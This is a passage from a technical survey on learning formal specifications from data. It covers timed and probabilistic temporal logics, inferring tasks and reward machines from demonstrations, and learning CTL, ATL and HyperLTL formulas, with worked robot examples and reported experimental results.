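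Ho and colleagues use a grouping that makes the number of distinctions finite for traces of bounded length and duration. Two traces with the same events belong to the same group if the total of every run of consecutive delays falls between the same two whole numbers, or equals the same whole number. The delays 0.4 and 0.7 belong with 0.3 and 0.9, because each delay is below 1 and both totals lie between 1 and 2. The delays 0.6 and 0.2 do not, because their total is below 1. No timed automaton with whole-number bounds can separate two traces in the same group. (For the 2.5-second deadline, one would measure time in half-seconds.)

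According to Ho and colleagues, earlier passive learners handled only deterministic specifications or limited kinds of timed regular expressions. Their method returns a formula in an extension of Metric Interval Temporal Logic, the part of MTL whose intervals are longer than a single point. Timed automata are more expressive in general, but they prove that a finite sample has a consistent formula in this extended logic exactly when some timed automaton can separate its examples. The same relationship holds between LTL and DFAs.

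The method reuses the idea of adding a proposition to the trace. When a good and a bad trace have the same events, it finds two events whose time difference is below some whole number c in one trace and above c in the other. It then adds a proposition such as F[0,c] finished and computes its value at every event from the recorded times. Once every good trace differs from every bad one even without the times, the LTL learner Bolt learns a formula that separates them. Nobody has to supply the extra proposition, and a short formula defines it, rather than the state of an automaton.

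The number in that formula can still be fairly arbitrary. In the scheduler example, every whole number from 4 to 12 separates the two traces, and the algorithm proposes 12. A job that finishes after 11.9 time units would then pass, although the only good example took 3.5.

Ho and colleagues' hardest test was a controller for a train gate, modelled as a timed automaton. They took good traces from the automaton and bad ones from a copy without its time limits, so the learner had to find the limits. Trained on at most 100 traces of each kind, the best formula correctly classified 94.48 per cent of 10,000 new traces, half of them good. The formulas average about 37 operators, which makes them hard to read. With 300 or more traces of each kind, Bolt ran out of time unless the method first removed redundant propositions. On the smaller samples, removing them lowered the accuracy and raised the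 average to more than 60 operators.

### How much the template gives away

The main objection to these methods is that the user often provides much of the answer. Given a template for settling, the learner can estimate how fast a signal settles, but it cannot identify some other property as the important one. Asarin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call automatically deriving whole theories from experiments a "science fiction scenario". They also warn that searching over templates would quickly cause a combinatorial explosion. Decision trees and neural learners relax the restriction, but they are still limited to a fixed list of shapes or a fixed arrangement of layers.

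This objection matters less in control engineering, where an engineer usually knows that a signal should settle and lacks only the numbers, so the template expresses what the engineer already knows. It is a more serious problem when the logs come from an unfamiliar system and nobody knows what kind of rule to expect.

Both TEAL and the method of Ho and colleagues can learn formulas without a template. In one of Ho and colleagues' tests, the target was "whenever p is false, q holds within 2 time units", and each trace had 20 events. The learner found a consistent formula in 17.5 seconds on its own, and in 3.6 seconds when given the part about q in advance.

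However, both methods start from propositions, so they cannot learn thresholds. For the docking robot, TEAL could search for the time of 2 seconds but not the distance of 0.1 metres. Bombara and colleagues' decision trees could search for both, but only because their list of formula shapes already includes F G applied to an inequality.

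## The case for inferring the task behind an agent's actions

Most of the learners described so far need labelled traces, or at least an assurance that the recorded runs were good. Robots' logs rarely come with either, and an agent can make sensible choices and still fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent in a grid of coloured tiles. It tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding the red ones, but a downward wind pushes it off course and it never completes the task. This run would mislead a learner if labelled positive and reveal very little if labelled negative. Yet most people who see where the agent was trying to go would guess the task correctly.

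Learning from demonstrations uses the same reasoning. The learner receives complete trajectories, including actions, and a model of the environment (usually an MDP), so it can compare the agent's actions with the available alternatives. It then looks for a task that would make those actions sensible.

### The trouble with plain rewards

The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function under which the agent's behaviour is roughly optimal. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current step. The agent maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to infer an automaton or a formula instead.

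One reason to infer the task instead of a Markovian reward is that the task may depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot that gets wet must dry off before it recharges. Whether it may recharge depends on where it has been, so a Markovian reward cannot express the rule unless the state records whether the robot is wet. Programmers often add such a flag by hand, but a learner can't choose the right flags before it has inferred the task. Adding the entire history to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with its length.

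A reward may also encode a different task when the workspace changes. Suppose a robot earns 10 for a delivery and receives a penalty of 2 for entering corridor B, with both discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A route that enters the corridor at step 1 and delivers at step 3 is worth 10 × 0.9³ − 2 × 0.9 = 5.49. A detour of 5 steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, so the robot avoids the corridor. If a shelf is moved and the detour grows to 7 steps, the detour is worth only 4.78, and the robot goes through the corridor under the same reward. The formula G ¬corridorB forbids entering the corridor in both layouts.

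Rewards also combine badly. If an agent is rewarded for deliveries and penalized for entering the corridor, enough of one can outweigh the other, so the sum doesn't specify the task "deliver and stay out of the corridor". Joining two formulas with "and" does specify it, as does running two DFAs side by side and requiring both to accept.

### What a Markovian reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction", in a grid where the state is the robot's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal from every position, and so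 is a policy that zigzags. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A Markovian reward determines a set of optimal actions for each state separately, and every policy that picks from those sets is optimal. (Some "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, are also out of reach.)

Abel and colleagues also provide a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to search for rewards that make the acceptable policies score higher than the others. They ran the algorithm on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no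 suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, which supports the complaint about workspaces.

Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people set, though, and one of the counterexamples demands a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. "Always move in the same direction" is a more natural task, and a Markovian reward can express it once the state includes the direction of the robot's first move. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing states can resolve another of the counterexamples.

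### Rewards with a memory

Researchers who prefer rewards can systematically add this kind of memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes the **reward machine**, a finite automaton that reads the propositions true at each step and outputs a reward on each transition. Its states are usually called nodes, to distinguish them from environment states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward is Markovian again once the node counts as part of the state, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning still work. Agents can also learn from less experience when the algorithm has access to the machine's structure.

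A reward machine solves the memory problem if someone supplies the machine or a learner can find it. It helps somewhat with changes to the workspace, since it can refer to "charger" instead of a position on the map. It does not help with the corridor, because the machine still gives numerical rewards that the robot can trade off against each other.

Reward machines can also count, even when the task doesn't seem to involve counting. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order. The machine has four nodes, one for each room the robot may need to visit next. Suppose the machine ignores every room except the next one and gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes a round by reaching D.

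Suppose the robot visits A and then walks the round backwards, visiting D, C, B, A on each lap. On the first lap, D and C come too early, B advances the machine, and A has no effect. On the second lap, only C advances it. On the third, D completes a round and earns a reward, and the final A starts a new round.

| Backward laps completed after the first A | Room the machine is waiting for | Does a further D pay? |
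|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | No |
| 1 | C | No |
| 2 | D | Yes |
| 3 | B | No |

After n laps, another D earns a reward only when n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A backward lap moves three of the nodes in a cycle, so the machine fails the test for star-free languages. LTLf can express only star-free languages, so no LTLf formula can pick out the traces whose last step earns a reward.

LTL can, however, easily express "patrol forever" as G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G F C ∧ G F D. If the robot visits every room infinitely often, it always reaches the next room in the order eventually, so the machine gives a reward infinitely often. If the robot ever stops visiting one of the rooms, the rewards stop too. LTL could also express the rule for when the machine gives a reward if visiting a room out of order ended the patrol, because the last room visited would then determine which one comes next. So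 LTL is enough to specify what the patrol should achieve in the long run, but training a robot with this machine requires knowing when it gives a reward.

### Reward machines and LTL compared

Reward machines are not strictly more expressive than LTL for stating objectives, even though automata are strictly more expressive than LTL. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing the policy rankings that 17 ways of stating an objective can produce. For all 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether one can produce every ranking the other can. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy it, and a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted reward.

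LTL cannot express degrees of success on a single run. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or violates it. A formula therefore cannot rank three such policies first, second and third, whereas a reward function can do so by assigning them rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

Reward machines that discount future rewards represent goals about the distant future poorly. Suppose a robot should eventually leave a room, and its policy is to leave with probability 0.001 at each step. It will eventually leave with probability 1, so it satisfies the LTL formula as well as any policy could. But if leaving earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the expected reward is only about 0.01. As the per-step probability of leaving approaches zero, so does the expected reward. The probability of satisfying the formula stays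 at 1 and drops to 0 only when the robot never leaves. Discounted rewards cannot reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected reward by only a tiny amount.

Neither argument involves counting. Subramani and colleagues also consider only policies that choose actions from the current state, which is a strange restriction for reward machines, whose purpose is memory. But they point out that a formalism that cannot express a ranking of these policies still cannot express it when policies have memory, so each of the two formalisms still expresses something the other cannot. They conclude that no formalism they studied is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

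### Scoring a task by the actions it predicts

To compare candidate tasks, a learner needs to know how likely the demonstrated actions would be if the agent had each task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use the principle of maximum causal entropy, which assumes that the agent tends to satisfy its task but is otherwise as random as possible. A completed run has value λ if it satisfies the task and 0 if it doesn't. The planner works backwards from there:

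- The value Q(h, a) of taking action a after history h is the average value of the histories it may lead to.
- The value of the history itself is V(h) = ln Σ exp(Q(h, a)), with the sum over all available actions.
- The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The larger λ is, the more reliably the agent satisfies its task. "Causal" means the predicted agent cannot base its choices on slips that haven't happened yet. An earlier method used plain maximum entropy, which lets the agent do so and therefore predicts an agent that is too optimistic about slipping.

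The **surprise** of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability. If every action had its intended effect, all runs that satisfy the task would be equally likely, and with λ = 10 each violating run would be about 22,000 times less likely. For a large enough λ, the surprise of a successful run would then be close to the logarithm of the number of runs that satisfy the task. A task therefore explains the demonstrations well if they satisfy it and few other runs do. On its own, this criterion would favour a task that only the demonstrations satisfy, so the learning method also gives weight to short task descriptions.

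Under this model, failed runs are still useful. The wind has the same probability of pushing the agent whatever its task, so only the agent's choices, and not its bad luck, count against a candidate task.

Computing these probabilities by listing every history is impractical. With four possible moves and two possible outcomes for each, there are 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion, histories of 15 steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia represent the histories with a binary decision diagram, which stores identical parts only once, and prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

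### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

A planner can score a candidate task, but the score doesn't show which candidate to try next. There are infinitely many DFAs, and a learner can't improve one by small numerical adjustments. Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) finds new candidates by making up labelled examples and passing them to an ordinary DFA learner.

The test task takes place on an 8-by-8 grid, where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 on each move. The robot must avoid lava and reach a charger, and if it gets wet it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. In one demonstration, the robot slips into water, goes out of its way to a drying tile and then heads for the charger. DISS repeats four steps:

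1. A SAT-based learner lists the 20 smallest DFAs consistent with the labelled examples so far, and DISS draws one at random, favouring small ones. At the start there are no examples.
2. The planner works out how an agent with this task would behave, and how surprising the demonstrations are.
3. DISS looks for a point where the agent could have left the demonstrated path, and where changing the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise. It samples a likely run that leaves the path there, and gives it the opposite label to the one the current DFA gives it.
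4. It adds this conjectured example to the collection and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and reach a charger". A short route leads from the water straight to the charger, so the robot's detour is surprising. DISS therefore labels the short route negative. The next DFA has to reject that route, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to require a visit to the drying tile.

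The labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. DISS scores each DFA by its size plus the surprise. It searches using simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, DISS goes back to an earlier set of examples that gave a good score. Wrong labels are more likely when two actions have the same effect, because DISS may then mark a successful demonstration as negative. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a variant that treats actions as equivalent until there is evidence that they differ.

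The experiments tested DISS on two problems. In the first, it received two complete demonstrations and could return any DFA over the four colours. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and the charger. The baselines were a search through DFAs in order of size and a version of DISS that picks the points of departure at random.

| Running time in seconds | Two complete demonstrations | One unfinished demonstration |
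|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 | 353 |
| DISS with random points of departure | 764 | 464 |
| Search in order of size | 617 | 820 |

The times flatter DISS a little, because it often returns to DFAs for which it already has a plan. The number of rounds is a fairer measure, and there DISS also found better-scoring DFAs much sooner than the other two methods. In the second problem it needed fewer than six. In both, the best DFA included the drying rule, although nobody had labelled a single run. The learned DFAs still differed from the correct one on some sequences that look the same in this grid within the planner's 15 steps. (Likewise, demonstrations in a grid without lava could never reveal that the robot must avoid it.)

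This is impressive for one or two demonstrations, but it is not evidence that the task required an automaton. LTLf can express all three rules:

G ¬lava ∧ F recharge ∧ G(water → ((¬recharge U dry) ∨ G ¬recharge))

The set-up even discourages learning rules that count. Before passing examples to the DFA learner, DISS removes the plain white tiles and merges repeated colours into one, "thus biasing towards DFA that do not count", as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put it. Two separate visits to the charger therefore become one if the robot crosses only plain floor in between, so the learner couldn't detect a rule about an even number of such visits. The researchers report that they needed these simplifications to make the random version work, so it's unclear how DISS would do without them.

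### Adding a description in words

People who demonstrate a task can usually describe it too, though they may leave things out. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) combines demonstrations with descriptions. In its version of the grid example, the user tells the robot to recharge and avoid lava but forgets to mention the drying rule, which the demonstrations imply.

The language model answers membership queries, such as whether it is acceptable to visit water and then the charger. They don't ask it to write the automaton, because when they tried this the result had a seemingly random structure. The prompt contains the description and the examples that DISS has conjectured so far, and the model must end its answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner queries a sequence on which two of the smallest consistent DFAs disagree, and moves on to another if the answer is "unsure".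 DISS then scores the resulting DFA and conjectures the next example.

The experiments used the same grid, two demonstrations and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B, with up to 32 queries per round. Without queries, the search never found a DFA within the allowed rounds that scored as well as the correct one. More queries generally led to better scores. Many runs recovered the correct DFA, and others found one almost indistinguishable from it in this grid. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good DFA.

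Allowing the model to answer "unsure" made a clear difference. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know the answer and then made one up, which added features to the DFA that neither the description nor the examples justified. The problem was worst when L\* generated the questions, because many of them concerned minor details and each could lead to another made-up answer.

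Current models are far better than Mixtral and might well need fewer rounds when the description is complete. But no model can reliably supply a rule that the user forgot and that common sense doesn't suggest, so the demonstrations would still be useful for learning such rules.

### Recovering a reward machine from behaviour

DISS is not guaranteed to find the right task. Shehab and colleagues prove such a guarantee for reward machines, but they assume far more data. In their setting, the agent knows which node its machine is in and follows an optimal maximum-entropy policy, which includes some randomness. The observer knows the environment, the labelling function, and the probability of every action in every state after every sequence of labels up to some length, but sees neither the rewards nor the node.

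If the agent behaves differently in the same state after two label sequences, the sequences must lead to different nodes. In the patrol, a robot in room A heads for B if it has just seen A, but heads for D if it has seen A, B, C and then returned to room A. This is much like the test for separate states in a DFA, except that it compares the agent's choices instead of the labels on the examples.

The learner collects all such pairs. A SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine that sends the two sequences in each pair to different nodes, much as in the search for small DFAs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning supplies the rewards.

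This identifies the machine only up to **policy-equivalence**. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal agents choose actions with the same probabilities in every state after every label sequence. Even unlimited observation of the agent in that environment could not distinguish them.

Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length |S| × u_max² are enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, a state of the environment and a node from each machine can combine in at most |S| × u_max² ways. Any longer sequence repeats a combination, so a shorter sequence ends in the same combination, as in the argument about loops for PSL. If the learned machine wrongly merges two long sequences, it therefore also merges two short ones that the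 solver is already required to keep apart.

For the patrol, with 16 grid cells and four nodes, this gives a length of 256. In practice, a length of 6 was enough. The solver found six solutions, and all of them were the true machine with its nodes in a different order.

| Task | States | Longest label sequence | Pairs to keep apart | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, repeated labels merged | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
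| Patrol, repeated labels kept | 16 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stack blocks in arrangements a, b, c | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stack a, then b, avoiding d | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

The patrol result is good evidence for this approach because the learner used sequences of six labels to find a reward rule that LTL cannot express. A formula learner would need longer formulas as the number of backward laps grew. The reward machine handles every lap correctly because the agent's behaviour reveals all four of the machine's nodes early on.

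Merging repeated labels makes the problem much smaller, but it assumes that seeing a label twice in a row has the same effect as seeing it once. The patrol machine satisfies this assumption even though it counts laps, but the automaton for an even number of pickups doesn't, because a second consecutive pickup has to take it back to "even". A learner that makes this assumption therefore can't find that automaton.

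The last task in the table shows how inference can lose a safety rule. The robot receives a reward of 1 at every step once it has stacked a and then b. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement d, it receives a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer can't distinguish success from failure by what it does next. The solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines when allowed four nodes, and with three it found a machine smaller than the true one that explains the behaviour equally well. A user who wants a specification that rejects runs through d therefore can't rely on the learned machine's nodes to separate those runs from successful ones.

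### Learning the labelling function as well

So far, someone has always had to supply the labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The solver also assigns a label to each state of the environment, and the pairs to keep apart are pairs of state sequences instead of label sequences. A length of |S| × u_max² is still sufficient.

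One test used a warehouse robot that goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to nine states, the learner identified the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone among the 16 cells, and gave the remaining cells a single label. The solver found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of nodes and labels. The solver recovered the patrol machine and its rooms in the same way.

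However, there are many more state sequences than label sequences. The patrol produced 414 million pairs at length nine. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed an active version that starts with short histories and collects machines that fit them. It then looks for a longer pair of histories that about half of these machines send to the same node and the other half to different nodes. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, the machines that send both to the same node are wrong. Roy and Huang's formula learner uses a similar idea, but it relies on a teacher to label a trace, whereas this one needs to know how the agent would act.

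| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs to keep apart | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

When it compared 200 candidate machines at a time, the active learner had narrowed the candidates to the true machine by length 13 in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

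Both papers assume a finite set of states and exact knowledge of how the agent would act after each history. A real log contains only a few of those histories, so the observer would have to estimate the action probabilities from them. The learned labels also have no names. The solver can group four cells by how they affect the robot's later behaviour, but someone still has to look at the warehouse to see that they are a danger zone.

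## Properties of choices, probabilities and sets of runs

Methods that infer a task from demonstrations treat the actions an agent could have taken as evidence, but the automata and formulas they return classify one run at a time. Some safety requirements can't be expressed that way. "A safe stop stays reachable" concerns the choices open to a robot, "failure has probability below 1 per cent" concerns how often its runs go wrong, and "two runs that differ only in a secret must look the same" concerns pairs of runs. Logics exist for all of these, but learning formulas in them requires a different kind of example.

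### Two machines with the same traces

Suppose an "open" drinks machine takes a coin and then offers tea or coffee. A "committed" machine selects tea or coffee when it takes the coin, and then serves only that drink. Both machines then wait for the next coin.

| | Open machine | Committed machine |
|---|---|---|
| States right after the coin | One, which can lead to tea or coffee | Two, one leading only to tea and the other only to coffee |
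| Traces | {}, {coin}, then {tea} or {coffee}, then the same again | The same |
| "After the coin, both drinks remain possible" | True | False |

These two machines have the same traces, so no LTL formula, PSL formula or automaton that checks single traces can separate them, however long the logs are.

A log can still contain the missing information if it records each machine's complete internal state. Runs of the open machine then pass through a single state after the coin and diverge from there, while the committed machine has two different states at that point. The labelling function removes this difference by mapping all three states to {coin}. Even with complete states, a log can show that a choice exists but not that it is absent, because a drink that nobody ordered during the logged period may still be available.

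Learners for such properties therefore usually take whole models as examples. The standard model is a **Kripke structure**, a finite graph in which each state is labeled with a set of propositions and has arrows to its possible next states. The open machine has four states and the committed machine has five.

### Logics for choices

**Computation Tree Logic** (CTL) puts a quantifier, either A ("on every run from here") or E ("on at least one run from here"), in front of every temporal operator. The safe-stop requirement is AG EF stop, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some run leads to a safe stop. The formula EX(EX tea ∧ EX coffee) is true in the open drinks machine's waiting state and false in the committed machine's.

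"Possible" becomes ambiguous when several agents act at once. EF stop is true even if the robot can stop only when a pedestrian steps aside. **Alternating-time Temporal Logic** (ATL) replaces the quantifiers with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, meaning that the agents in group A can guarantee the outcome whatever the others do. The stronger safety requirement is ⟨⟨⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F stop, where the empty group means that the rest must hold however everyone behaves. ATL formulas are learned from game structures, in which the agents' combined actions determine the next state.

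As with LTL, there is a simple test for whether any consistent CTL formula exists. Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same propositions and every next state of either one is bisimilar to some next state of the other. On finite structures, CTL can separate two states exactly when they are not bisimilar. Pommellet, Stan and Scatton, in *SAT-based Learning of Computation Tree Logic* (2024), turn this into a method for writing a consistent formula, much like the first-difference method for LTL. On the drinks machines, it works backwards from the drinks:

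1. The proposition "coffee" separates the state that serves coffee from the state that serves tea.
2. The open machine's coin state can lead to coffee, so EX coffee separates it from the state committed to tea. Similarly, EX tea separates it from the state committed to coffee.
3. The open machine's waiting state therefore has a next state that differs from both next states of the committed machine's waiting state, which gives EX(EX coffee ∧ EX tea).

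This happens to be the intended property. A search for the smallest formula would do worse, because AX EX tea also separates the machines and has only three subformulas. That formula requires tea, but not coffee, to remain possible after the coin, so a machine that serves only tea would satisfy it.

### Learning CTL and ATL with a SAT solver

Pommellet and colleagues extend Neider and Gavran's SAT encoding, as does *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024). The variables that describe the formula stay almost the same. The others now record whether each subformula is true in each state of each model, instead of at each position of a trace. The constraint for EX φ is easy, since EX φ is true in a state exactly when φ is true in at least one of its next states.

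For operators that look further ahead, a rule relating each state to its next states is not enough. Suppose the rule makes EF stop true in a state exactly when stop is true there or EF stop is true in some next state. If the robot is stuck in a state that leads only back to itself, and stop is false there, the rule only requires EF stop to have the same value as itself, so the solver can pick either value.

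The encoding avoids this by working in rounds, as an ordinary model checker does. Round 0 marks the states where stop holds, and each later round adds every state with a marked next state. Bordais and colleagues use as many rounds as the model has states, after which no more states can be marked. Pommellet and colleagues use fewer, stopping at the length of the longest path that never repeats a state.

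For ATL, additional variables record which agents belong to the group at each node of the formula. A state is added to the marked set if the group has a combination of actions that leads into the set regardless of what the other agents do.

Bordais and colleagues tested their learners on randomly generated models, which they sorted into positive and negative examples using common formulas. Each run had a time limit of 2,400 seconds.

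| | CTL | ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 144 | 144 |
| Models per sample | 20 to 120 | 10 to 60 |
| States per model | 1 to 40 | 1 to 20 |
| Distinct subformulas in the target | 3 to 6 | 2 to 7 |
| Example of a target | AG(p → AF q) | ⟨⟨⟩⟩G((p ∧ ¬q) → ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G p) |

One of the CTL targets was AG EF q, which has the same form as the safe-stop requirement. As the samples grew, run times stayed reasonable for small targets but rose noticeably for larger ones. Leaving out "until" made CTL learning 46 per cent faster on average. For ATL, an encoding designed for turn-based games reduced run time by 52 per cent. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) proved in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* that the problem is NP-hard for CTL as well as LTL, so larger formulas are likely to remain difficult.

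A model with 40 states is tiny compared with a model of a robot in a building, and someone has to supply it. Supplying one is realistic when the models already exist. Pommellet and colleagues want to explain how a faulty implementation differs from the original protocol. They test their tool by introducing errors into models and learning a formula that separates the two versions. Bordais and colleagues suggest explaining why some positions in a game are good and others bad. If a robot is known only from its logs, building the model would probably be harder than learning the formula.

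### Tasks about what an agent could do

The same issue arises for rewards in the *modal* tasks that Skalse and Abate discuss in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Suppose a robot must never enter a place it cannot get out of. Driving down a ramp into a basement meets this requirement if a lift can bring the robot back up, but violates it if the lift is broken. The robot's states and actions up to that point are identical in both cases, so a reward that depends only on them must be the same.

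In a single fixed building, LTL can express the requirement with the help of a new proposition, "escapable". A model checker can compute the places from which the robot could still get out, and the labelling function can mark them with this proposition. The requirement is then G escapable, and a penalty for entering any other place might serve as a reward. Adding an alternating proposition lets LTL express parity in the same way. But the new labels are valid only for that building, and someone has to recompute them if it changes, for example when the lift breaks down.

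It must also be clear which moves the model includes, because this changes what AG EF stop means. If the model includes every move the robot can physically make, the formula can be true even if the trained policy would never choose to stop. If it includes only the moves the policy might make, the formula requires that the policy itself could still stop the robot.

### Learning formulas with probabilities

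**Probabilistic LTL** (PLTL) sets a threshold on the probability that a run satisfies an LTL formula. For example, P<0.01[F failure] requires the probability of failure to be below 1 per cent. Evaluating a PLTL formula requires a *Markov chain*, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions. Fixing a policy in an MDP produces such a chain.

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, learn such formulas from Markov chains labelled positive or negative. They know of no earlier exact learner for this logic. Their tool, PriTL, has three parts:

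1. It lists LTL formulas from small to large, leaving out those that simplify to an earlier one.
2. For each formula, a model checker computes the probability that it holds in each chain. If the lowest probability among the positive chains exceeds the highest among the negative ones by more than a set tolerance, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two.
3. If a formula does not separate the chains alone, PriTL tries to combine it with others using "and" and "or".

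The experiments used policies for an 8-by-8 frozen lake with two campsites, a and b, and several holes, h. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its intended direction a third of the time. Reinforcement learning produced ten chains for each task, and the chains in a sample had between 900 and 3,200 states in total.

| Task of the positive policies | Task of the negative policies | Learned formula | Seconds |
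|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a and avoid holes | Reach a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 |
| Reach a and avoid holes | Only one of the two | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 |
| Eventually stay at a, avoid holes | Reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a] or P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 |
| Keep visiting and leaving a, avoid holes | Eventually stay at a, avoid holes | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 3.9 |
| Reach a and b, avoid holes | Reach only one of them, avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

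These formulas explain well how the two groups of policies differ, and PriTL found them quickly. They are less suitable as requirements, because they leave out whatever both groups do. The last formula doesn't mention holes. It also guarantees only that more than 49 per cent of runs reach both campsites, since the runs that miss a and the runs that miss b may be different.

In another test, the positive policies were good at reaching a and then b, and the negative ones were poor at it. With larger samples, PriTL returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which omits the order of the two visits.

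The thresholds need similar caution because they depend on which bad examples the user has. Suppose every acceptable robot fails on at most 0.5 per cent of runs and the best unacceptable one fails on 20 per cent. The midpoint rule would permit failure on just over 10 per cent of runs. If the best unacceptable robot instead fails on 3 per cent, the gap is smaller than the tolerance of 5 percentage points used in the experiments, and the second step would not select "never fail" as a separating formula. A user who wants the 1 per cent limit has to set it by hand, or supply examples close to it and lower the tolerance.

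Roy and colleagues also compared two versions of a protocol in which A and B exchange secrets. PriTL found that B was more likely to learn A's secrets first in one version than in the other, and needed less than 1.5 seconds each time. With more than five secrets on each side, it found no formula of size 6 or less that separated the versions. Because the search covers every PLTL formula within its limits on size, nesting and tolerance, this result rules out a separating formula within those limits.

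All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. An engineer who has only logs would need, for example, 299 independent runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that failure has probability below 1 per cent.

### Comparing runs with HyperLTL

A **hyperproperty** is a property of a set of traces. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023) gives information flow, knowledge and robustness as examples. The best-known logic for them, **HyperLTL**, adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. A secrecy requirement for the delivery robot could be

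∀π ∀π′ (G(order_π ↔ order_π′) → G(turn_π ↔ turn_π′))

Under this formula, if two runs have orders at the same steps, the robot turns at the same steps in both. The customer's name does not appear in the formula, so two runs that differ only in the name must look the same to someone watching the robot turn. Ordinary LTL is the part of HyperLTL with a single quantifier.

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) gives a small example of why labels on single traces are no longer enough. The formula ∀π ∀π′ G(a_π ↔ a_π′) requires all traces to agree on a at every step.

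| Is a true? | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace t₁ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace t₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace t₃ | No | Yes | No |

Traces t₁ and t₂ together satisfy the formula, as far as the table shows, and t₃ satisfies it on its own. All three together violate it, so labeling t₃ as a bad trace would be wrong.

Violations of this kind are at least easy to show. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) notes that finite parts of finitely many traces are enough to explain a violation of a *hypersafety* property, and here two traces suffice. Other hyperproperties require every run to have a partner, such as another run that looks the same but has a different customer. A log with only one run violates this requirement, and adding a second run can repair it. If a run's partner is missing from the log, the system may be leaking the customer's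 name, or the partner may not have been recorded.

HyperLTL can't distinguish the drinks machines, because they have the same set of traces and so satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas. Looking at many runs together is therefore different from looking at the choices within a run, and a requirement that involves both needs a richer logic than either CTL or HyperLTL.

### Mining hyperproperties from recorded runs

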